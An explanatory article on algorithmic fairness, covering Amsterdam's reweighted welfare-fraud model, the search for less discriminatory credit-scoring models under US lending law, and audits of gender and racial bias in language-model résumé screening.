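In an invented set of 1,000 past investigations, 300 are of people with a non-Western nationality and 700 are of people with a Western one. Staff labelled 60% of the first group and 47% of the second as worth investigating, 509 people in all. The weight for a non-Western applicant with that label is 0.300 × 0.509 ÷ 0.180, or 0.85.

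| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 180 | 0.85 | 152.7 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 120 | 1.23 | 147.3 |
| Western, worth investigating | 329 | 1.08 | 356.3 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 371 | 0.93 | 343.7 |

After weighting, 50.9% of each group has the label, so guessing an applicant's nationality from the other inputs no longer helps the model predict the label. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions as this table, though its exact weights may have differed.

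### When reweighting recovers the truth

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) treats the fairness correction as a way to make a model more accurate. It assumes an advantaged group with reliable data and a disadvantaged group whose favourable cases are partly missing or mislabelled.

Suppose an employer has records of 900 workers from the disadvantaged group. Half had strong applications, and two-thirds of these did well in the job. One-third of those with weak applications did well. The employer then loses the records of two-thirds of the workers who did well.

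| | Did well | Did badly | Did well, after the loss | Did badly, after the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applications | 300 | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| Weak applications | 150 | 300 | 50 | 300 |

In the surviving records, most people with strong applications did badly, so a model that minimises errors will reject the whole group. Counting each surviving success three times restores the original proportions exactly. But to know that the factor should be three, the employer has to assume that the group's true success rate is 50%, the same as the other group's.

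Wrong labels are harder to repair. If the employer instead recorded two-thirds of the successes as failures, the strong applicants would appear as 100 successes and 350 failures, and the weak ones as 50 and 400. Counting each recorded success five times would bring the overall success rate back to 50%. The model would again accept strong applicants and reject weak ones, but it would estimate a strong applicant's chance of success at 59% instead of the true 67%, because the mislabelled people would still be in the data as failures.

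Blum and Stangl prove a stronger result for a different correction. They require the model to accept the same share of successful people in each group, the criterion that Nancy Cole proposed for job tests. Even with badly damaged data, this requirement can produce the model that would have been best on the undamaged data. The proof assumes equal true base rates, equally predictable groups, labels that are not too noisy, a sufficiently large advantaged group and unlimited data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any distribution of data, provided that the most accurate model on the undamaged data already meets the fairness criterion and is robust.

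These results help only someone who already has reason to believe that the gap in the records is false. The reweighting calculation is the same whether or not the gap is real. If the 60% and 47% in the reweighting example were the true rates, the weights would train the model to underestimate one group's rate by about nine points and overestimate the other's by about four, imposing parity on groups that differ.

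The gap in Amsterdam could have come from how caseworkers chose whom to investigate. For example, 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants might submit the same number of faulty applications. If caseworkers investigated 100 of the Dutch applicants, some on weak grounds, and 78 of the non-Dutch applicants, and found 47 faulty applications in each group, the recorded rates would be 47% and 60%, even though the true rates were equal. This would fit the finding that caseworkers wrongly investigated Dutch people more often. The city could have tested this explanation by investigating a random sample of applicants.

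### Whether closing one gap must widen another

On the 2021–22 applications, reweighting nearly equalised the false positive shares of people with Western and non-Western nationalities. The model also seemed better than the caseworkers, improving accuracy by 20% in internal tests. In *Researchworthiness*, a public notice about the system in the Algorithm Register, the city said the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

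The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch people, however, widened substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap also grew. The digital-rights advocate Hans de Zwart had warned the city that equality for migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of subgroups such as migrant women. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 10% of migrant men and 20% of an equal number of migrant women, the rate for migrants overall would be 15%. If it also wrongly flagged 15% of everyone else, comparing migrants with everyone else would show no gap.

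The impossibility theorems show that certain gaps between groups cannot all be zero, but the gaps can still all shrink together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in concluding that such trade-offs are mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ, and that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. If a better model halved the false positive and false negative rates of both groups in the Lighthouse table, the gaps between the groups in those rates would also halve.

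| Gap between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants, in percentage points | First model | Error rates halved |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.0 |
| False negative rate | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 1.1 |

Reweighting the training data cannot narrow every gap by itself, because it adds no information about the applicants. More informative inputs or more reliable labels might narrow them all.

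Some of the measures can be equal at the same time. If a model flagged 35% of each group and wrongly flagged 14% of each group, the groups would have the same flagging rate, the same false positive share and the same false discovery rate of 40%. With base rates of 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants, the false positive rates would still be 35% and 26%. Equalizing the city's chosen measure was therefore compatible with equalizing the false discovery rate, which it had rejected, but innocent non-Dutch applicants would still have been flagged more often than innocent Dutch applicants.

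### The live pilot

The city began using the reweighted model on new applications in 2023. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), a Dutch law journal article, reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408. Staff then used a checklist to decide whether each flagged case needed an investigator. Applicants could opt out of the scoring, but none did.

Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps had reversed since the first test.

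Accounts conflict on how well the model found faulty applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the model's performance fell substantially in the pilot. Investigations increased, and each was about as likely as before to find a problem. According to openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the city concluded that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the two methods were not compared on the same applications. The city's claim of an improvement is therefore hard to establish, and the model clearly did not deliver the reduction in investigations it was built for.

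In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The city had spent roughly €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. The city's official reason was that it could not rule out bias with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever do that, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to minimise it. The decision also returned screening to the caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, wrongly investigated women and Dutch people more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the reporters that stopping the project was also a decision in favour of a biased process.

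### Why the correction failed

Reweighting alone cannot explain the reversal. The corrected model had shown almost no gap by nationality on the 2021–22 applications, and its weights did not change when the pilot began. Either something else differed, such as the applicants or the way staff judged them, or the result was partly chance.

A change in the applicants is a plausible explanation. The data scientists had chosen weights to offset a pattern in past investigations. If that pattern was weaker among people who applied in 2023, the same weights would push scores too far in favour of non-Dutch applicants. In the scanner example from medical imaging, a correction for one hospital similarly caused errors at another. The results for sex are harder to explain this way, because the city had not tried to correct the model's bias against men. Changing the weights for nationality could still have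 affected men and women differently through the shared inputs.

The threshold was almost certainly too low. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56, but faulty applications were much more common in its training data than among ordinary applicants. Suppose half of the training cases and 7% of new applications were worth investigating, and that cases with the same label otherwise looked alike in both groups. A score of 0.56 would mean odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27, in the training data. Multiplying this by 0.07 ÷ 0.93 gives odds of 0.096 for new applicants, or a chance of about 9%. To flag only people with a chance above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

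This could account for the many unnecessary flags, and Lighthouse Reports considers it easy to fix. It does not explain the direction of the gaps as well. Lowering a threshold can change the gaps because it also flags people with middling scores, who may be spread differently across groups, but the published results do not show that this happened.

The number of applications was small enough for chance to matter. If men and women each submitted half of the 1,582 applications, and half of the 408 flags were wrong, a 22% difference would correspond to about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.94 to 1.58, which includes 1, meaning no difference. These proportions are assumptions, but they suggest that the result for women is weak evidence for either a real reversal or a fair model.

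The labels may have changed as well. In the first test, experts rechecked flagged applications knowing that their answers would affect nobody. In the pilot, staff made real decisions with a new checklist. If they became more willing to clear Dutch applicants or women, more of the flags against those groups would count as false positives, even if the model's scores were as good as before. The gaps in the pilot ran in the same direction as those in the caseworkers' earlier decisions, as one would expect if staff judgments contributed to both, though this could also be a coincidence.

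A larger pilot would have reduced the uncertainty from chance, and having two people independently judge the same applications would have shown how subjective the labels were. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. More time would not have settled whether the original gap was real unless the city had also investigated a random sample of the people the model did not flag.

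### Using sensitive data to test for bias

Amsterdam needed applicants' nationality to reweight the training data and compare error rates, even though the model did not use it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Nationality, sex and age are not special categories, so Amsterdam could test for gaps by nationality more easily than by ethnicity, but ordinary data protection rules still apply to all three. Çapkurt recounts, for example, that the Dutch data protection authority found that the national benefits agency had unlawfully used second nationality in a risk model.

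The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 after Smart Check had ended, treats systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Article 10(5) of the original Act lets providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The provider must restrict access to the data, keep them from being passed to others, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A city that builds its own model would count as a provider.

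In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. The proposal would have extended the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI built by someone else, and would have loosened the requirement for the processing from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". Organisations have to follow the wording that legislators adopted in 2026, which may differ from the proposal.

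An organisation that is allowed to use the data must still decide which gaps to correct. Ceccon and colleagues point out that EU rules require developers of high-risk systems to look for bias and reduce it, but do not specify how. Hilde Weerts reached a related conclusion in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which helps to oversee the Act. According to the Cursor article *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, from Eindhoven University of Technology, fairness measures can show how large a difference between groups is, but not whether it is justified or which population to use for comparison. The institute now thinks regulators may need to look beyond bias tests to judge the risk of discrimination.

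The GDPR prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists individual applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to the city, which ran them and returned only totals for each group. This protected the applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign of manipulation, though the city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report.

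## Credit scoring: searching for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap

A lender can usually build many models that predict default about equally well, and some leave a smaller gap between groups than others. In the United States, some lawyers and computer scientists want lenders to search for a model with a smaller gap and use it. The lender compares whole models by their errors and gaps, so it doesn't have to decide whether postcode or income is biased. Amsterdam's data scientists, by contrast, had to assume that the gap in their records was false before they corrected it. The lender must still choose how to measure errors and gaps, and it knows who repaid only among the people it lent to.

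### Why equally accurate models treat groups differently

Model multiplicity means that many models perform about equally well on a task but make different predictions about particular people. It arises because a lender's data rarely single out one best formula. For example, the length of a credit history and the number of past accounts may carry much the same information, so a model can rely on either. Many fitting procedures also involve chance, such as random sampling of past loans, so running the same procedure twice gives different models.

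In this invented example, 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 85 in group A and 75 in group B would repay it. The lender can choose between two models.

| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, refused | 5 | 19 | 10 | 14 |
| Would default, refused | 7 | 17 | 8 | 16 |
| Would repay, approved | 80 | 56 | 75 | 61 |
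| Would default, approved | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Approval rate | 88% | 64% | 82% | 70% |

Each model refuses 24 people who would repay and approves 16 who would default. If all the loans have the same size and terms, the lender earns the same from both, but Model 2 narrows the gap in approval rates from 24 percentage points to 12. With Model 2, five more applicants in group B who would repay get loans, but five more in group A are refused. Only a model that wrongly refuses fewer people in total could approve more applicants who would repay in one group without refusing more of them in the other.

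In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and her co-authors argue that multiplicity should change how courts treat less discriminatory alternatives. Plaintiffs have usually had to find the alternative themselves, without the lender's data or software. Black and her co-authors would require lenders to make a reasonable search. They reason that a model is not "necessary" if the lender could have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparate effect. They also believe that such an alternative exists in nearly all cases, and others have since tested this claim.

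### How lenders search

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about what US lenders do in practice. All the interviewees who worked at regulated lenders described a unit responsible for fair lending. Its staff typically first review the model's inputs, then measure the gap between groups in the model's decisions. Many lenders do not ask applicants their race, so they estimate it from surname and address. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. In the example, it is 73% for Model 1 and 85% for Model 2, so only Model 2 meets the four-fifths (80%) threshold used in employment.

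If the gap is large, the staff look for an alternative. Most interviewees described drop-one, in which analysts remove one input at a time and retrain the model without it. This produces only one candidate per input, and it works poorly when many inputs jointly carry group information. A few lenders train thousands of candidates with different designs and choose the one with the smallest gap among those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original. Executives then decide whether to adopt it, and they may reject the advice and accept the legal risk.

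Lenders' fear of disparate treatment makes the search harder. Many do not let the people who build a model see data on race, or even the results of the test for disparate impact. One engineer said modellers would be told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its modellers a tool that estimates the gap but limited how often they could run it, because they might be able to infer the demographic data from 150 runs.

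Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, replace trial and error with an optimisation problem. Let f₀ be the lender's current model. Their program looks for the model f that minimises

gap(f), subject to WR(f) ≤ WR(f₀) and WA(f) ≤ WA(f₀).

Among people who would repay, WR is the share a model wrongly refuses, and among people who would default, WA is the share it wrongly approves. The program considers only linear models, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. It reports the best model it has found and a lower limit on the gap that any linear model could achieve on those data. If the model's gap equals that limit, it is the best possible linear model. If no model satisfies the conditions, or the best one barely reduces the gap, the lender has evidence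 that no useful linear alternative exists.

### What counts as "equally well"

Overall accuracy is too loose a standard, because the two kinds of error cost a lender different amounts. Say it lends $10,000 and earns $2,500 in interest if the borrower repays, but loses the $10,000 if she defaults. It should then approve anyone whose chance of repaying is at least

10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 2,500) = 80%.

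This is the same as refusing anyone with a default risk above 20%. A model that wrongly refuses ten fewer people and wrongly approves ten more is just as accurate, but it costs the lender $75,000 more. Gillis and her co-authors avoid this problem by requiring that neither error rate rise.

Lenders have no common standard for judging whether two models perform equally well. Among those that Black and colleagues studied, some compare accuracy, some forecast dollars lost, and some use the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays. One frustrated interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. Two interviewees saw a double standard. They said a lender may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but reject a much smaller loss when the purpose is to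 narrow a racial gap.

One lender instead compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate. If the model does not widen the past gap between groups, the lender considers the fair-lending risk low. This treats the whole recorded gap in defaults as legitimate signal, which is the assumption that failed in the hospital case.

Federal guidance has changed repeatedly. In 2020 the US housing department said that an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that some added cost would not rule an alternative out. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) read these statements and the case law as pointing to a middle course that nobody has defined.

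### What searches have found

Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on three public data sets. The most relevant data set contains 10,459 credit records from the scoring company FICO. The existing model was a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities. It refused sound borrowers with a short credit history 13.9 percentage points more often than other sound borrowers. The alternative model cut this gap to 3.3 points. It also made fewer errors of both kinds, refusing 50.9% of sound borrowers instead of 52.3% and approving 8.6% of defaulters instead of 9.6%. A short credit history is not a protected attribute, although some auditors use it as a stand-in for one.

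Other results are weaker than they look. In a German data set of 1,000 people, the search used 200 people and 56 inputs, and one alternative refused no sound borrowers, while the existing model refused 36.2% of them. A formula with that many adjustable weights can fit the peculiarities of 200 people, so the result probably would not hold for other borrowers. In three other audits of the German data, the alternative approved more defaulters than the existing model did, and the researchers accept that these alternatives do not qualify. The reduction in the gap held up on fresh data in 15 of the 18 audits overall.

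In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested a simpler search. They retrained a model up to 100 times, chose the version with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data, and measured that version on another set. The table shows the average change when the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Utility is the share of qualified people selected minus a weighted share of unqualified people selected.

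| Type of model and how it was varied | Change in gap, in percentage points | Change in utility, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, new samples of data | −4.5 | −1.1 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression, new samples of data | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Random forest, new random seed | −0.6 | +1.3 |
| Random forest, new samples of data | −1.0 | +1.2 |

A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of questions. With the random forest, the search both narrowed the gap and improved performance, but the gain was small. With logistic regression, narrowing the gap reduced performance. On the German data, the search made no significant difference.

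Hays and his co-authors found more room for improvement. They retrained three types of model thousands of times on data about income, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percentage points from one version to another, while accuracy usually varied by less than five points. But they trained each model on part of a sample of only 3,000 records, and lenders may have millions. The researchers expect models trained on more data to differ less, which would leave less to gain from retraining.

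*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) compared five types of model on 2021 US mortgage applications, rather than retraining one type. The random forest was the most accurate, with a median accuracy just above 67%, but its false positive rates for Black and white applicants differed by 43 percentage points. The difference was 10 points for logistic regression and 4 for k-nearest neighbours, and both were fairly close to the random forest in accuracy. The figures need some caution because the column for a combined measure called "equal odds" repeats another column instead of following the stated formula, which would give the random forest about 34% instead of 24%.

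None of these experiments combined real repayment records with applicants' race. The income and employment data contain no loans, the FICO audit compared people by length of credit history, and the mortgage data record lenders' approval decisions rather than repayment. Samad and colleagues do cite earlier work on mortgage underwriting and pricing models that reported a 13% reduction in racial disparities in approvals with no loss of accuracy. Their own organisation, the National Fair Housing Alliance, produced that work with FairPlay, a company that sells such searches to lenders.

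### What a search can prove, and when it may stop

A plaintiff who already has the lender's data can almost always produce a model that looks better on that data. Laufer and colleagues show this with a rule that approves exactly the past applicants who repaid, plus every new applicant. No lender could use this rule, even though it is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap on the new data. Lenders guard against such results by testing a model on data they have held back, but by the time of a lawsuit there may be no unseen data left. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose that a court ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform as well on future applicants, and be suspicious of a much more complicated model.

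They also answer a common defence, that groups with different base rates force a lender to choose between accuracy and equal approval rates. This is true only of a model that is already nearly perfect. In the example of 200 applicants, a perfect model would approve 85 people in group A and 75 in group B. To equalise the rates, the lender could refuse ten sound borrowers in group A, which would cost it 10 of the 160 good loans. A lender that gives equal weight to the two error rates can measure a model by

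share of sound borrowers approved − share of defaulters approved.

The perfect model scores 1 on this measure and the equalised version scores 0.94. Models 1 and 2 both score 0.85 − 0.40, or 0.45. So a set of decisions with no gap would earn the lender far more than Model 1 or Model 2 does, but choosing that set requires knowing in advance who will repay. The calculation shows that a trade-off isn't mathematically inevitable, but not that anyone can build the better model from the available inputs.

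Finding the very smallest gap can take an impractical amount of computing, although in theory a lender with full information could get close to it efficiently. Critics of the proposed duty have a related worry, that a lender could search forever and still face a plaintiff with a slightly better model. Hays and colleagues offer a stopping rule for a lender that keeps retraining models by the same random procedure. Let u be the smallest gap found so far, t the number of models trained, and δ the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The expected improvement from one more model is at most

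u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))].

The expression in square brackets is an upper limit on the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, and u is the largest possible improvement. With a gap of 10 percentage points and δ at 5%, the limit on the expected improvement is 1.1 points after 60 models and 0.1 points after 1,000. The lender stops when this limit falls below the smallest improvement that would justify the cost of training another model.

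The rule is cautious. In the experiments, the true gain from training another model had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, well before the formula could guarantee a gain that small. The extra models add little cost here, since each cost about $0.00004 to train. But the guarantee covers only repeats of the same procedure, so a lender could satisfy the rule and still miss a better alternative that uses different inputs, another type of model or a more reliable label.

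A lender acting in good faith will also reject some models that later turn out to have smaller gaps. When Laufer and his co-authors searched among random forests, the model they chose was the best of the candidates on new data in only 30% to 37% of trials. They therefore advise against penalising a firm just because it considered and rejected a model that later looked better.

### Repayment is known only for approved applicants

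All these comparisons require the lender to measure how well a model predicts repayment, but the lender can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it matters most for applicants on whom two models disagree.

Suppose an alternative model would refuse 60 people whom the bank approved and approve 60 whom it refused. The bank's records show that six of the 60 people it approved defaulted and the other 54 repaid. At $2,500 earned on each repaid loan and $10,000 lost on each default, the bank made $75,000 on those 60 loans. Nobody knows how many of the 60 people the bank refused would have defaulted.

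| Default rate among the newcomers | Profit from the newcomers | Change from the old model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $75,000 | None |
| 20% | $0 | −$75,000 |
| 30% | −$75,000 | −$150,000 |

The alternative may therefore be equally good for the bank or much worse, and a test on past borrowers cannot show which. The missing outcomes can also hide a good alternative. If the old model overestimated the risk of lending to one group, many of the people it refused in that group would have repaid, but the bank never sees the repayments that would reveal the error.

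The bank could find out how often the people it normally refuses would default by lending to a random sample of them. If it made 200 such loans and a quarter defaulted, it would lose $125,000 and learn the default rate to within about six percentage points. It would also have to wait, since defaults can take years to appear.

Otherwise, researchers have to make assumptions about the missing outcomes. Samad and her co-authors assume that every approved mortgage was repaid and that every refused applicant would have defaulted. On that assumption, a model is accurate if it agrees with the lender's past decisions, so reproducing any discrimination in those decisions counts as predicting correctly. Amanda Coston and her co-authors designed a search that accounts for the missing outcomes, but it produces a collection of models and picks one at random for each application. Gillis and colleagues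 object that a refused applicant could keep applying until she drew a model that approved her.

### When a more accurate model widens the gap

The search uses the lender's current model as its benchmark, but lenders often replace that model with a more accurate one. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tarun Ramadorai and Ansgar Walther compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In their model of a credit market, machine learning also widened differences in interest rates between and within groups.

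A better model can have this effect because it separates people whom the old one treated alike. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, the old model gives everyone a default risk of 18%, and the bank approves anyone below 20%. A new model correctly divides group A into 80 people at 15% and 20 at 30%, and group B into 60 at 10% and 40 at 30%. The average risk in each group is still 18%, but the bank now refuses 20 people in group A and 40 in group B. The more accurate model has created a gap of 20 percentage points in approval rates where there was none. If the old model had put everyone at 22%, the bank would have refused them all, and the same kind of improvement would have led it to approve some of them.

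Fuster and his co-authors attribute most of the change to the new models' greater flexibility in relating inputs to default, and less of it to their ability to work out a borrower's race from other data. If they are right, removing proxies would not undo most of the change. Their finding is compatible with searching for a fairer model of similar accuracy, but it makes the choice of starting model important. An alternative that is as accurate as the old model may be less accurate than the new one, so a lender that adopts the most accurate model before searching raises the accuracy that every fairer candidate must match.

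### Lenders still sort the inputs

The search does not free lenders from judging inputs, because they also have to avoid disparate treatment. Some keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs, and usually remove those they consider proxies for a protected attribute. Nirek Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for compiling such lists. It looks for the value or range of an input in which a group is most concentrated, and calls the input a proxy if the group's share there reaches

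T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the strength of evidence the lender requires. With B at 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the applicants and 37% for one that makes up 3%. The test can detect a rare but revealing answer that an overall correlation would miss. The lender still has to choose B, and Sharma accepts that it may keep some inputs, such as credit scores, that differ between groups.

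The paper also describes a way to alter a proxy instead of deleting it. In California income data, people recorded as "some other race" made up 11.7% of the total but 29% of those with the least education. Deleting education lowered a model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. An altered version of the education variable reduced that group's share of the least-educated category from 29% to 16% and kept about three-quarters of education's contribution to accuracy.

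However, the method alters the input by adding a correction calculated from the model's other inputs. The model still receives those inputs, so a flexible enough model could learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. The altered input reveals less about race on its own, but all the inputs together reveal as much as before. Sharma acknowledges that the test covers only one input at a time. The online lender Upstart employs Sharma, funded the research and has applied for patents on the method. The paper tests the method on artificial and census data, not on loan data.

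### US lending law since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. According to the order, the disparate-impact doctrine all but requires businesses to consider race to avoid liability, and so conflicts with equal treatment of individuals. The order also directs the agencies that enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to review their pending disparate-impact cases.

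Supporters of searching for a fairer model see no difference in treatment, because every applicant faces the same formula and the formula does not use race. An opponent can answer that the lender picked the formula because of its results for racial groups. This disagreement is why many lenders hide demographic data from their own modellers.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went further with its July 2026 rule, which removed the effects test from Regulation B. In its proposal, the Bureau cited the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes but lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it allowed disparate-impact claims in employment and housing. The rule's opponents, some of whom sued in October 2026, rely on the Act's history. The old regulation stated that Congress had intended an effects test like the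 one in *Griggs*.

The Bureau can change its regulation but not the Act. Black and colleagues point out that the rule leaves open whether the Act itself prohibits disparate impact, and that courts have consistently held that it does. The Supreme Court decided the question for housing in 2015 but has never decided it for credit.

States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact. A college's default rate may well help predict whether a former student repays. Under the approach described here, the company would have to find out whether a model without that rate,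 or with a different weight on it, predicted repayment about as well, but it would not have to decide whether the rate was signal or bias.

Without federal pressure, lenders may stop searching. In interviews before the rule changed, most people told Black and her co-authors that regulators' routine examinations were the main reason for the work, ahead of private lawsuits. Without the legal risk, one lawyer said, "we wouldn't even do this review". Lawsuits seem to have some effect. *Enforcing Fair Lending* (Maury, Suher and Zhang, 2026) examines legal actions against mortgage lenders from 1991 to 2023. After settling claims of discrimination against Black borrowers, lenders refused significantly fewer Black applicants, and there were signs of a similar change at other banks in the same city. The study covers discrimination cases in general, so it does not show how much of the change depended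 on the disparate-impact doctrine.

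## Résumé screening: from Amazon's tool to language models

In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program for ranking job applicants. Engineers had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". It also marked down graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers stopped the program from reacting to those terms but could not be sure it would not penalize women through others, and Amazon disbanded the team.

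Many employers now use large language models for screening. These programs learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions about a résumé. Most were not trained on the employer's own hiring records, so Amazon's experience does not predict how they will treat women. Several research groups have tested them, with conflicting results.

### Identical applicants with different names

The usual test for bias comes from field experiments on human recruiters. In the best-known experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

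In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a similar test on 14 language models. They took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. Each model answered yes or no to whether an applicant should get a phone interview. Other pairs compared men with women. The table shows five of the models, with gaps in percentage points.

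| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.1 in favour of white names | 1.9 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.8 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 in favour of Black names | 2.1 in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7 in favour of Black names | 0.2 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results could be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested. The other four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' adjustments to their models' behaviour after initial training first reversed the old bias and then reduced it. The audit cannot confirm this explanation, and only one of the models dates from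 2023.

The averages also understate how often a name mattered. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest race gap, gave different answers to the two members of a pair in 3,643 of 24,024 cases, or 15%. Its net gap of 3.0 points implies that about 2,180 of these decisions favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one, so most of them cancelled out in the average. Some of these differences probably reflect a reaction to a particular name rather than to race, but the applicant still loses an interview for a reason unrelated to the job.

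In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found that language models estimated higher salaries, on average, for men than for women with the same résumé. They turned each of 2,484 anonymised résumés into 12 versions, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation. Each model did this twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. When the models considered the whole profile, average salary estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences by race varied much more from model to model.

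A Japanese study found the opposite for gender. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female names. Averaged across five models, the female versions scored 0.16 points higher on a scale of 1 to 10. When the researchers told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, the advantage was still 0.14 points, and the reduction was not statistically significant.

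Removing the names eliminated almost the entire advantage. However, the male and female versions differed only in the name, so without it the models received identical text and any remaining gap had to be random variation. Real résumés contain other clues to a person's sex. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name.

### Why the audits disagree

The studies disagree partly because they use different cues to signal identity. Gao and colleagues changed only names, whereas Keita and colleagues also changed titles such as "Mr.", pronouns and some descriptive wording. A male candidate might be a "technical lead" and a female one a "people manager". To separate these effects, Keita and colleagues combined male names, titles and pronouns with the female wording, and vice versa, in 300 of the résumés. The table shows how much each change raised the salary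 estimate when the model played an ordinary recruiter.

| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-style wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% | +0.6% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +3.7% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the male advantage came from the wording. Whether this is bias is debatable, since an employer might have a reason to pay a technical lead more than a people manager. For the other three models, a male identity raised the estimate even when the wording stayed the same. In the senior role, this effect was significant only for Llama.

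The direction of the bias can also depend on the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 recommended women for interviews more often in the first audit, while a DeepSeek model estimated higher salaries for men in this one. These results are compatible because an employer can interview more women and still offer them lower salaries. An auditor who checked only one of these decisions and generalized from it would be wrong about which gender the other favors.

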